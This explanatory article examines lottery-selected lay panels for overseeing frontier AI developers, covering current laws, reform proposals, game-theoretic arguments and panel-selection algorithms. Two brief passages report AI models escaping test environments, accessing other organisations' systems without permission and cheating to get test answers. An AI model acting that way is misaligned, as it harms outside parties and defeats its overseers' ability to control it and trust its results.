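# Selecting lay oversight panels for AI by lottery

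## What a lottery-selected panel is, and what overseeing frontier AI involves

Sortition is the selection of the members of a public body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents chosen by lottery to hear evidence, discuss a public question and make recommendations, usually once. Some scholars and campaigners now want to use sortition to choose lay overseers for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These overseers would form an oversight panel, a body of lay people with a continuing duty to review what AI developers, auditors or regulators do. Because of that duty, the panel could not disband after reporting, as an assembly can. It would have to be a standing panel, which continues indefinitely while its members serve fixed terms and newcomers replace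 them.

Ancient Athens filled most of its magistracies by lot, along with juries of typically 501 men, though it elected its generals. A magistrate generally served for a year, could not hold the same post twice, and had to account for his conduct on leaving. English courts used juries from the mid-12th century, but sheriffs picked the jurors, and Parliament introduced selection by lot only in 1730. The current wave of assemblies owes much to British Columbia, which convened one on its electoral system in 2004. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit that promotes the method, counts 733 lottery-selected deliberative processes between 1986 and October 2023, and they became more frequent from 2010. Assemblies also go by the names citizens' juries, panels or councils, depending on size and country.

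### How organisers recruit a panel

Recruitment usually takes two lotteries. First, the organisers invite a large random sample of residents, often 10,000 to 30,000. The people who accept form the pool. The organisers then draw the final members from the pool, typically 50 to 200 people, within quotas that set a minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given characteristic, such as an age band, gender, region or income level.

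Quotas can give some pool members a better chance of selection than others. Suppose organisers want 100 members, send 20,000 invitations and get 800 acceptances. Suppose too that 60% of this pool has a university degree, against 35% of the population, and that the quota allows exactly 35 graduates. Then 35 of the 480 graduates in the pool get a seat, and 65 of the 320 non-graduates do. If the draw treats people within each group alike, a graduate's selection probability (the chance that a given pool member ends up on the panel) is about 7%, and a non-graduate's is about 20%. Everyone had the same chance of an invitation, but the chances in the second draw have to be unequal for the panel to match the population. With half a dozen quotas at once, the calculation is much harder, so organisers use a selection algorithm.

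Quotas can only correct for what the organisers measure. If people who accept the invitation trust government more than those who ignore it, or have more free weekends, the panel will have a self-selection bias even if its ages and regions match the census.

A one-off assembly goes through this process once. A standing panel of 100 with two-year terms needs 50 new members every year, and more if members drop out. Organisers therefore often name alternates, who agree in advance to replace members who leave.

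### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

Oversight starts inside the companies. The major developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test their models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks were voluntary at first. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made them compulsory for large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A framework must describe how the company defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties to check for that risk, and how it weighs the results before release. The company sets these thresholds itself, but the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework.

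Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI models or audit a developer's safety claims. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. In the essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the Yale political scientist Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, object that the labs both engage these evaluators and write the thresholds they apply. They propose adding a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments.

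The federal government does some testing of its own. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A voluntary federal framework for frontier models followed in August, but the administration was not publishing it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), circulated by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for the framework's release, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews as well.

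The newest layer is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies undertook to do four things:

- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use;
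- keep an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them;
- give an independent committee of the board the job of receiving all these reports and seeing that the company fixes what they turn up.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them: an internal team and an external auditor by December 31, 2026, minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and an "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the same date. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

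State law is firmer, though only California's is in force as of December 2026. The comparison below follows a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
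| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The place of lay people in these arrangements

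The published terms of these laws and pledges don't reserve a seat for lay people in the oversight of developers. The public gets a reporting channel instead. The California Legislature told the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism through which a developer "or a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. The office must review reports from developers, but the law says only that it "may" review those from the public. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) provides for the same kind of channel in the same words. The New York act gives people no private right of action, according to the insurance and risk publisher IRMI, so they cannot sue under it if nothing comes of a report.

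Illinois is even less open, judging by the lawyers' summaries. The confidential channels that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes are for employees with safety concerns. A lay panel could not carry out the annual audit, because the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The panel could at most read what the auditor produces.

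The closest thing to a mixed public body in the California act is a 14-member consortium that plans a public computing cluster, a task unrelated to safety. Three seats go to labour organisations and three to stakeholder groups such as consumer advocates. Officials appoint all 14 members, and the consortium dissolves once it has delivered its plan. The state's Department of Technology reviews each year which models and companies the act should cover, and it must take input from "academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The department may consult others, but the act does not list ordinary residents among those it must hear from.

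The White House Accord has no lay element either. On the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he did not say who might sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same report cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. The poll is evidence of concern, but not that respondents would give up their weekends to sit on a panel.

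### Four oversight tasks and what they demand

"Oversight" covers jobs that require quite different things of the people who do them. Four stand out in the present arrangements, and in each of them somebody already makes decisions or could. The ratings in the table are judgements, and the reasons for them follow.

| Task | Technical knowledge | Speed | Secrecy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
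| Setting how much risk is acceptable | Moderate | Months | Low | Low |
| Reviewing safety reports | High, or independent advisers | Weeks | Medium to high | High |
| Approving or delaying a release | High | Days to weeks | Very high | High, with members on call |
| Responding to incidents | Very high | Hours to days | Very high | Constant |

**Setting how much risk is acceptable.** The state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that leaves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but they do not set how likely such an incident may be before a company has to stop. One developer could tolerate a yearly chance of one in a thousand and another one in a hundred thousand, and both could satisfy California's duty to publish a framework. Experts can estimate the chances, with wide margins, but expertise does not settle how much danger is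 worth accepting for a given benefit, or on whose behalf. Panel members would need to follow an argument about probabilities and know roughly what the models can do, but they would not need to run the tests. They would have time to deliberate, since a company has to review its framework only once a year, and secrecy would be little obstacle because the frameworks are public apart from redactions. A new panel could take up the question each time, though it might reverse the limits an earlier one had set.

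**Reviewing safety reports.** In California, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, by default every three months. Illinois will also require yearly audit reports. Reviewers have to judge whether the evidence supports the company's claims, which is difficult because a report may describe every test accurately but omit an important one. Lay members would struggle to notice the omission without their own advisers.

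Access is also difficult because companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois auditors will see the unredacted text, but a developer may forbid them to take notes or copies and require them to read it on its premises. A panel that saw only the public version would have to rely on the auditor for the rest. Members of a panel that saw everything would have to be willing to sign confidentiality agreements and perhaps travel to a company's offices. Much of the value comes from comparing reports over time and noticing that a threshold has moved or that a fix promised in spring is missing from the autumn report. A panel that replaced all its members at once would lose that value.

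**Approving or delaying a release.** Nothing in the California act lets an outsider hold a model back. The developer may publish its transparency report at the moment of release, which leaves no time for anyone else to object. A panel with this task would need a new legal power and a waiting period in which to use it. The waiting period would probably be short, because each week of delay costs the developer money and may let a rival get ahead. A panel that meets one weekend a month could miss a two-week window. Its members would also learn what an unreleased model can do, including anything dangerous, and a leak could help attackers or move share prices. Companies choose their own release dates, so the panel would have to be ready all year.

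**Responding to incidents.** Somebody has to find out what a model did, cut off its access and warn the people affected. This task has the shortest deadlines, which by law run from 24 hours to 15 days. The public cannot see the reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law and, for reports on internal use, limited access to personnel with "a specific need to know".

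California's statutory definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Such an episode meets the definition only if it caused death or injury, if it caused catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A panel limited to this definition might wait years for its first case, while one with a wider remit would have regular work, much of it in computer forensics.

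Reviewing how a company and an agency handled a past incident, by contrast, can take months and demands much the same of a panel as reviewing safety reports does. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so a panel working from it could not tell which company to question.

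## Arguments and proposals for lottery-selected oversight of frontier AI

Proposals to have people chosen by lottery govern AI began to appear within months of ChatGPT's release. According to Equality by Lot (2023), a blog about sortition, the technologist Aviv Ovadya was not sure early that year that anyone could govern generative AI, but thought the most plausible way was to let a random selection of the people it affects decide how to curb it. Some later authors want a worldwide deliberation about what AI is for, and others want a permanent body with some power over AI companies. Few of them say much about who would serve, or for how long.

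### Proposals from 2023 to August 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the psychologist Gary Marcus told Congress that the United States needed an AI agency comparable to the Food and Drug Administration. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, pointed out that neither man had mentioned the public. They proposed a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights to inform its development, while local assemblies wrote policies to suit particular legal systems. The United Nations would commission the process, and groups of stakeholders, including leaders in AI, would design and organise it. Former members of citizens' assemblies would join the governing body. They cite as a precedent the Conference on the Future of Europe of 2021–22, which had four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens.

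Landemore also proposed a role for lay members at a single company, OpenAI, which had put its for-profit business under a board whose mission was to protect humanity's interests. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas argued that an assembly drawn from all over the world should replace the appointed board members or sit with them. Landemore and Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation described the proposal in 2024 in Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens’ Assembly*. Lay members would have helped run a developer, a much greater power than reviewing one, and the assembly's role would have been permanent because a company always needs a board.

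A coalition of campaigners worked on the global version in the same year. Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito brought together specialists in AI and in citizen engagement and published an options paper on global citizen deliberation. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, list the four steps it recommended:

- develop "institutional docking", presumably a formal link to a body that could act on the results;
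- invest in deliberation at scale;
- create infrastructure for learning;
- connect the work to social movements.

They say all four contributed to the plans for a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which its organisers launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It was to begin with climate and turn to AI in early 2026. A permanent assembly like this could recruit new people for each subject instead of keeping a standing panel. In 2026 Connected by Data also became interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance.

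In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne argues for something closer to a standing panel. He is responding to essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who fear that once AI can do people's work, the powerful will lose their reason to invest in people, much as oil revenue lets some rulers ignore their citizens. Vergne thinks Drago and Laine put too much faith in elections and parliaments. He proposes parallel juries for safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons, with a "meta-jury" to settle conflicts between them and a public ledger of every hearing, vote and expert brief. If each jury had 150 members, like the French climate convention he cites, the four would need 600 people, not counting the meta-jury.

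Vergne's claim that such panels could keep pace with AI is doubtful. The French convention met for seven long weekends spread over 2019 and 2020. That is quick for legislation, but a company may allow only a couple of weeks to decide whether to release a model.

Kevin Frazier, who heads a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, made the most concrete proposal. It concerns model "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and rules developers train a model to follow. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The Council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, or members of the public who had gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The US government's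 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the submissions, evaluate how models trained on each constitution behaved, and reconvene the Council if new capabilities made one inadequate.

Companies could ignore the result, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the three constitutions. Frazier expects few to give up that business, and he expects private customers to start preferring the same standard. The contract requirement would influence the values of models the government buys, but it would not let the Council read safety reports or hold back a release, and it would not affect models that companies kept for their own use.

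In August 2026, Landemore returned to the global scale with *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which proposes a plan for the possibility that time is short. It would begin with a mass consultation through the chatbots of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, each of which reports around a billion monthly users. AI models would condense the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then deliberate with each other online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct the draft. In the last and slowest step, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed a global assembly able to ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. Only the assemblies' members would be chosen by lottery.

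Landemore acknowledges that a document based on chatbot users' input would have limited legitimacy because those users may not represent humanity. She cites an analysis by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. Unchecked models could therefore skew a "global" text towards one part of world opinion. She also wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly, so that companies do not end up controlling a process they started.

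| Proposal | Members and term | Convener | Force of the result | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global and local assemblies (2023) | Not given | United Nations | Would inform AI development and local policy | Apparently one process |
| Assembly on OpenAI's board | Worldwide membership; number and term not given | Not given | A share of the board's authority, or all of it | Continuing |
| Parallel juries | Not given | Not given | Not given | Continuing |
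| AI Constitution Council (June 2026) | 100 for two years, plus a three-month briefing | Not given for the draw; CAISI can recall members | Condition of federal contracts | Continuing |
| Three-stage consultation (August 2026) | Not given | AI companies, then governments and the UN | Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights: no court could enforce it | One sequence over several years |

Frazier is the only author in the table who gives a headcount and a term, but he does not say how many people the organisers would invite, whether members would be paid, or who would replace those who left. Members would commit to 27 months. Because the briefing comes before the term, organisers would have to train the next hundred members while the current hundred were still serving, and start recruiting them well before that. Frazier writes of "subsequent Councils", which suggests that all the members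 would leave together. If so, a new Council would inherit three constitutions without any member who remembered why the previous Council had chosen them.

### The race as a stag hunt

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang proposed that the assembly take on a more specific job, helping rival companies and rival governments slow down together. The heads of the leading labs agree that the race may be going too fast, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown, but nobody stops. Landemore and Tang explain this by two nested races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. The American companies and officials who oppose binding rules mostly argue that China would win if America slowed down, so the race between countries is the excuse for the race between companies.

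Landemore and Tang think the race to build frontier AI is a stag hunt, though many people describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, which comes from a parable of Rousseau's, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, and each would leave only for fear that someone else will. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one lab or country can win by continuing to race.

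Suppose, for illustration, that six labs each value a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any other lab races at 0. A lab should then slow down only if it thinks the chance that all five rivals will hold back is above 60%. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, that chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the lab races even though it would prefer a shared slowdown. If it thinks each rival is 95% likely to hold back, the chance is about 77%, and the lab slows down even though its preferences haven't changed.

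In a prisoner's dilemma, more trust would not help. Racing while everyone else held back would be worth more than 10, so a lab would race even if it were certain that its rivals would hold back. If the stag hunt is the right model, the players need assurance more than coercion, and no world authority has to force them to hold back. According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness all parties believe.

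The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see enough to verify whether a lab was keeping to the agreed pace. But because the labs hire these evaluators and set their thresholds, a rival reading a favourable report could not tell whether the model was safe, the threshold was loose or the evaluator wanted to keep the client. The Chinese government would have even less reason to trust an evaluator working for an American company.

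Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, gives an example of how problems can stay unknown outside an AI company. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment to get the answers and hacked into another AI company's servers. OpenAI admitted in its report that its models had cheated before, but the problem came to light only when an outside company was harmed. Landemore and Tang's proposed remedy is an independent assembly that would represent humanity's diversity.

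The premise that nobody would rather have the lead in AI than a shared pause looks doubtful in Washington. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump rejecting a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that would prefer the lead, and no witness could change his mind by reassuring him. Landemore and Tang answer that the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, so the disagreement comes down to how dangerous one thinks the technology is. The public seems closer to their view. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, though, and the respondents had not spent weekends hearing evidence from both sides.

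Even if the premise holds, the argument supports an independent witness more than a lay one. Assembly members could not inspect a model themselves, but they could appoint the evaluators, set the thresholds and hear the results. That would fix both defects that Landemore and Tang identify, though a joint inspectorate of governments could do the same. A lottery would also keep any state or company from picking the members. That would reassure people only if Washington and Beijing both let someone else run an honest lottery on their territory.

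The witness would also have to last as long as the slowdown. Hunters keep their posts because they can see the others keeping theirs, and an assembly that disbanded after four weekends could not vouch for anyone's conduct in the following year. This argument therefore depends on a standing panel, or on assemblies convened at short intervals. It is also hard to reconcile with Landemore's August plan, in which the labs would run the opening consultation on their own platforms. If an evaluator cannot reassure rivals because a lab hired it, a constitution drafted by the labs' own models would not reassure them either.

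### The case for choosing by lottery

Much of the general case for sortition rests on equal chances. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes a democratic lottery as one that gives every person a roughly equal chance of selection, producing a small-scale copy of the population. Nobody has to be rich, well known or well connected to get a seat. In practice, only the chance of being invited is equal, because the second draw is unequal by design. Advocates can fairly reply that elections give most people a far smaller chance of holding office.

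A lottery also makes a body harder to capture. A company can't fund or cultivate future members because nobody knows who they will be until the draw. Vergne counts this among the main benefits, and he is probably right for an assembly that meets for a few weekends, but members who serve for two years are easier to find and court. Companies can also influence members through their training, without approaching them directly. Frazier would have AI experts in government and industry compile the Council's training materials, with CAISI probably vetting them.

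In the Denizen podcast episode *Citizen's Assemblies with Claudia Chwalisz*, Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, argues that random selection removes the short horizon of the electoral cycle, along with campaign finance and the lobbying that comes with it. This argument has some force for AI, because the benefits of a new model arrive at once and the worst risks may arrive after the next election. But panel members could still be influenced by the prospect of a job, since an AI company might want to hire someone who has learned a great deal about frontier AI. A standing panel would need rules about this that a weekend assembly could do without.

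Advocates also expect the public to accept the results more readily. Frazier thinks a large share of Americans would reflexively challenge anything Congress decided about the values of AI models. Landemore and colleagues point to Ireland, where assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to successful referendums that changed the constitution. But the whole electorate made the final decision in the Irish cases, so these cases are poor evidence that people would accept a panel's verdict without a vote.

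### Deference, accountability and organised politics

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), opposes giving lottery-selected panels the power to decide. Members hear evidence, argue with one another and often change their minds, while everyone else keeps the views they already had. If the panel's conclusion binds the public, she argues, people have to defer to strangers whom they did not choose and whose reasoning they have not followed. The members' resemblance to the population does not help, because the more they learn, the less their opinions match those of the people they resemble. Lafont would instead have panels challenge official decisions or alert the public to neglected issues, and leave the deciding to the public.

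Several of the proposals already partly answer Lafont's objection. Landemore's global constitution would have only reputational force, and she would ideally combine the assemblies with referendums. Nobody would have to obey a panel that reads safety reports and publishes its opinion. The objection is strongest against a panel with the power to block a release, because everyone waiting for the model would have to live with the decision of a hundred people they could not vote out.

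Landemore replies more bluntly that a handful of companies and a couple of governments are deciding for everyone now. The public did not choose the executives who set the risk thresholds either. This comparison is fair to make with companies but much weaker with legislatures, which are elected and do sometimes act, as the California, New York and Illinois laws show.

Chwalisz welcomes the fact that members chosen by lottery need not please voters, but this also means voters cannot punish a member who was lazy or did a company a favour. Frazier's design has a partial substitute, since a later Council could amend or replace the constitutions its predecessor chose, but this would not penalise the members responsible. Vergne relies on his public ledger, which would work for a debate about acceptable risk but not for release decisions or incident reports, where the hearings would contain secrets.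 Neither Frazier nor Vergne suggests anything like the Athenian requirement that magistrates account for their conduct on leaving office.

Scholars of political organising make the more basic complaint that advocates of sortition picture citizens as disinterested individuals who reason their way to agreement. They say people mostly form their political views as members of groups and press their interests through those groups. DemocracyNext praises assemblies for rising above the "zero-sum adversarial dynamics of typical politics". These critics see that as a flaw, because parties, unions and movements face each other repeatedly, and the losers accept defeat because they expect another chance. An assembly whose members go home has no followers to mobilise when a government shelves its report. The critics add that President Macron's assemblies do not seem to have ended French discontent.

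Their preferred example is the American debate over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, which David Robinson recounts in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families, who understood fairness differently. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of those involved could accept, and the participants were not chosen by lottery. In Minnesota, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural organisers helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, even though its allies had only a one-seat majority in the state senate.

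The critics accept that occasional deliberation can supplement organised politics, which leaves room for a panel that does not try to replace it. Unions and consumer groups could campaign on a panel's findings, and Landemore hopes for something like this when she imagines NGOs citing the global constitution. The critics' emphasis on repeated dealings also favours a standing panel over a one-off assembly, because members with overlapping terms would at least learn which companies had broken promises to the panel before. They would still have no constituency behind them, and the compromise in the kidney case took ten years, which is too slow for frontier AI.

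### Which decisions to give an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four jobs and gives a different answer for each about what an assembly should decide, whereas people making this argument often treat it as one job.

Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. They have time to think, and they don't have to work out why a system failed. The French climate convention is the model because it turned a long-term emissions target into proposals while debating who should carry the burden.

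Xiyue would not have lay panels diagnose technical incidents. The task suits them poorly because it needs speed and specialist knowledge, and because sharing the details with a large group might create new dangers. This does not imply that lay people cannot grasp the basics of an incident.

In an emergency, officials have to act at once, but the public has an interest in what they may do. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can move quickly within them. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the institutions had acted legitimately.

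The decision to release a particular model does not fit neatly under any of the scheme's four headings. An assembly could set the level of risk at which a company must wait, but somebody would still have to judge whether a given model had reached it.

Review after the fact also depends partly on diagnosis. To judge whether an agency acted properly in an emergency, reviewers need to know what it knew at the time and which options were technically open to it, so they still need advisers and access to confidential material.

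An assembly's decisions about values may need revisiting, even though setting values looks like the easiest of these jobs to give to a single event. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* raises this concern in its plans for a global assembly. It imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that found air pollution important and climate change a problem for the distant future. People could have cited that verdict for years as proof that the public had already considered climate change. AI changes faster than the climate does, so an assembly's judgement about acceptable risk could go out of date within a year or two, and organisers would have to recruit another assembly.

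## Mathematical results on drawing a panel from volunteers

Frazier's council of 100 randomly selected Americans would come from a pool of volunteers, as assemblies do. The draw would have to meet the quotas, give volunteers fair chances of selection and prevent cheating. Computer scientists have worked seriously on this problem since about 2019. They have proved that these aims conflict and used records of real assemblies to measure how much organisers must compromise.

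### Why organisers set quotas

If everyone invited accepted, a plain lottery would give all residents the same chance of a seat, but it could still produce a lopsided panel. A group that makes up 5% of the population would get two of 40 seats on average. Each seat has a 95% chance of going to someone outside the group, so the group gets no seats with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and at most one seat about 40% of the time. With ten non-overlapping groups of this size, at least one would get no seats in about 77% of draws.

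Larger panels are less likely to leave out a small group. With 100 seats, a 5% group gets no seats only 0.6% of the time. But large groups can still be unbalanced by chance. In a post introducing Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia's *No Stratification Without Representation* (2019), Gölz writes that if the organisers of Ireland's citizens' assembly had ignored gender, about 15% of draws would have produced at most 45 women and at least 54 men.

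Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that organisers can't draw uniformly from the whole population when only a fraction of it is willing to serve. A uniform draw from the volunteers would carry their self-selection bias into the panel.

Quotas correct for both chance and skew. If organisers want to balance only one characteristic, such as gender, they can get 20 women and 20 men by drawing 20 names at random from the women in the pool and 20 from the men. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and it stops working when there are many characteristics. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and ten regions make 240 combinations, and a panel of 40 can't reserve a seat for each. Organisers therefore set separate quotas for gender, for age and so on, and let the draw determine the combinations.

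### The problem in formal terms

A pool of *n* volunteers competes for *k* seats. Each volunteer has one value for each feature the organisers care about, such as "45 to 64" for age. The quotas set a minimum and maximum number of panel members with each value, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. A valid panel is any set of *k* volunteers that meets all the quotas.

A selection algorithm need not make all valid panels equally likely. If λ(P) is the chance that it draws panel P, then the selection probability of volunteer *i* is the total chance of the panels that include *i*:

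π(*i*) = sum of λ(P) over all valid panels P that contain *i*

Every panel has *k* members, so these probabilities always add up to *k* and average *k/n*. Quotas nearly always make it impossible to give everyone an equal probability of *k/n*, as in the earlier example of graduates and non-graduates.

Finding even one valid panel can be hard. There are about 1.7 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 20 people from 250, too many to check. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, proved that, under widely accepted assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Three features are enough to make it hard. For example, a panel of 30 might have to include exactly one person from each of 30 towns, one from each of 30 trades and one speaker of each of 30 languages. If the only potter and the only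 Welsh speaker among the volunteers are different people from the same town, no valid panel exists. Less obvious clashes may involve a dozen people, and a search can run through an enormous number of combinations before finding one. Real quotas are looser than this, and modern software can usually solve the problem.

### Four algorithms and seven volunteers

A small example shows how the algorithms differ. Suppose seven people volunteer for a two-person panel that must include one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without. Ana, Bea and Cleo are women with degrees, Dan and Ed are men without degrees, Fay is a woman without a degree, and Gus is a man with one. Ana, Bea and Cleo can each sit with Dan or Ed, but Fay can sit only with Gus, so there are seven valid panels.

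No lottery over these panels can give everyone an equal chance of 2/7, or 28.6%. Whenever Ana, Bea or Cleo gets a seat, Dan or Ed gets the other, so the two men's chances always add up to the same total as the three women's.

**LEGACY** is the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, used before 2021. It fills one seat at a time. At each step the program uses a rule of thumb to exclude volunteers who look likely to make some quota impossible to meet later, then picks at random from the rest. The rule is based only on the next step and is meant to produce some panel that meets the quotas. Nobody sets the volunteers' chances of being selected, which result from this process.

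In the example, a simplified version of this method draws the first person uniformly from all seven and the second from whoever still fits. If either Fay or Gus is drawn first, the other is certain to be drawn second, so each has a 2/7 chance of selection. Ana, Bea and Cleo each have a 5/21 chance, and Dan and Ed each have a 5/14 chance. The result is tolerable here, but it can be much worse on real pools.

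**LEXIMIN**, which Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues introduced, sets the selection probabilities before drawing the panel. It makes the lowest probability as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. In the example, let *p* be the chance of the panel of Fay and Gus. The other six panels share the remaining 1 − *p*, so Ana, Bea and Cleo get (1 − *p*)/3 each. Raising *p* increases Fay's and Gus's chances but reduces those of Ana, Bea and Cleo, so the lowest chance is highest when all five are equal, at *p* = 1/4. These five then get 25% each, while Dan and Ed get 37.5% each.

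With a real pool, the program can't write down every valid panel in order to weigh them like this. It doesn't have to, because a theorem of Carathéodory's guarantees that some lottery over a small set of panels, no more than there are volunteers, is as fair as any lottery over all of them. LEXIMIN finds such a set by column generation:

1. Start with a few valid panels.
2. Work out the fairest possible lottery over those panels alone.
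3. Use an integer-programming solver, software for optimisation problems with whole-number answers, to find the valid panel whose addition would improve fairness most.
4. Add it and go back to step 2. If the solver returns a panel that is already in the set, the current lottery is the fairest there is.

The program then draws one panel from that lottery. In the example, five panels are enough: Fay with Gus (25%), Ana with Dan (25%), Bea with Ed (25%), Cleo with Dan (12.5%) and Cleo with Ed (12.5%). Everyone has the right individual chance, but Ana and Ed can never serve together. Another run of the software might pair people differently and satisfy the fairness rule equally well.

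**GOLDILOCKS** comes from Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*. They wanted nobody's chance to be too low or too high, because a very high chance gives volunteers a reason to lie. GOLDILOCKS minimises

max(π) / (*k/n*) + γ × (*k/n*) / min(π)

The first term grows when the luckiest volunteer's chance is far above the average, and the second when the unluckiest volunteer's chance is far below it. The weight γ sets their relative importance, and Baharav and Flanigan mostly set it to 1. In the example, the minimum falls at *p* ≈ 0.30. Compared with LEXIMIN, this slightly lowers the chances of Dan and Ed, which are the highest, and those of the three women. The method also uses column generation.

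**MAXENTROPY** drops the aim of equal individual chances and instead makes every valid panel equally likely, which maximizes entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the draw is. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes the rule in a way that is easy to explain to a politician: draw *k* volunteers at random, check the quotas, and draw again if the panel fails. In the example, seven of the 21 possible pairs are valid, so this takes three attempts on average. With a real pool it would be far too slow.

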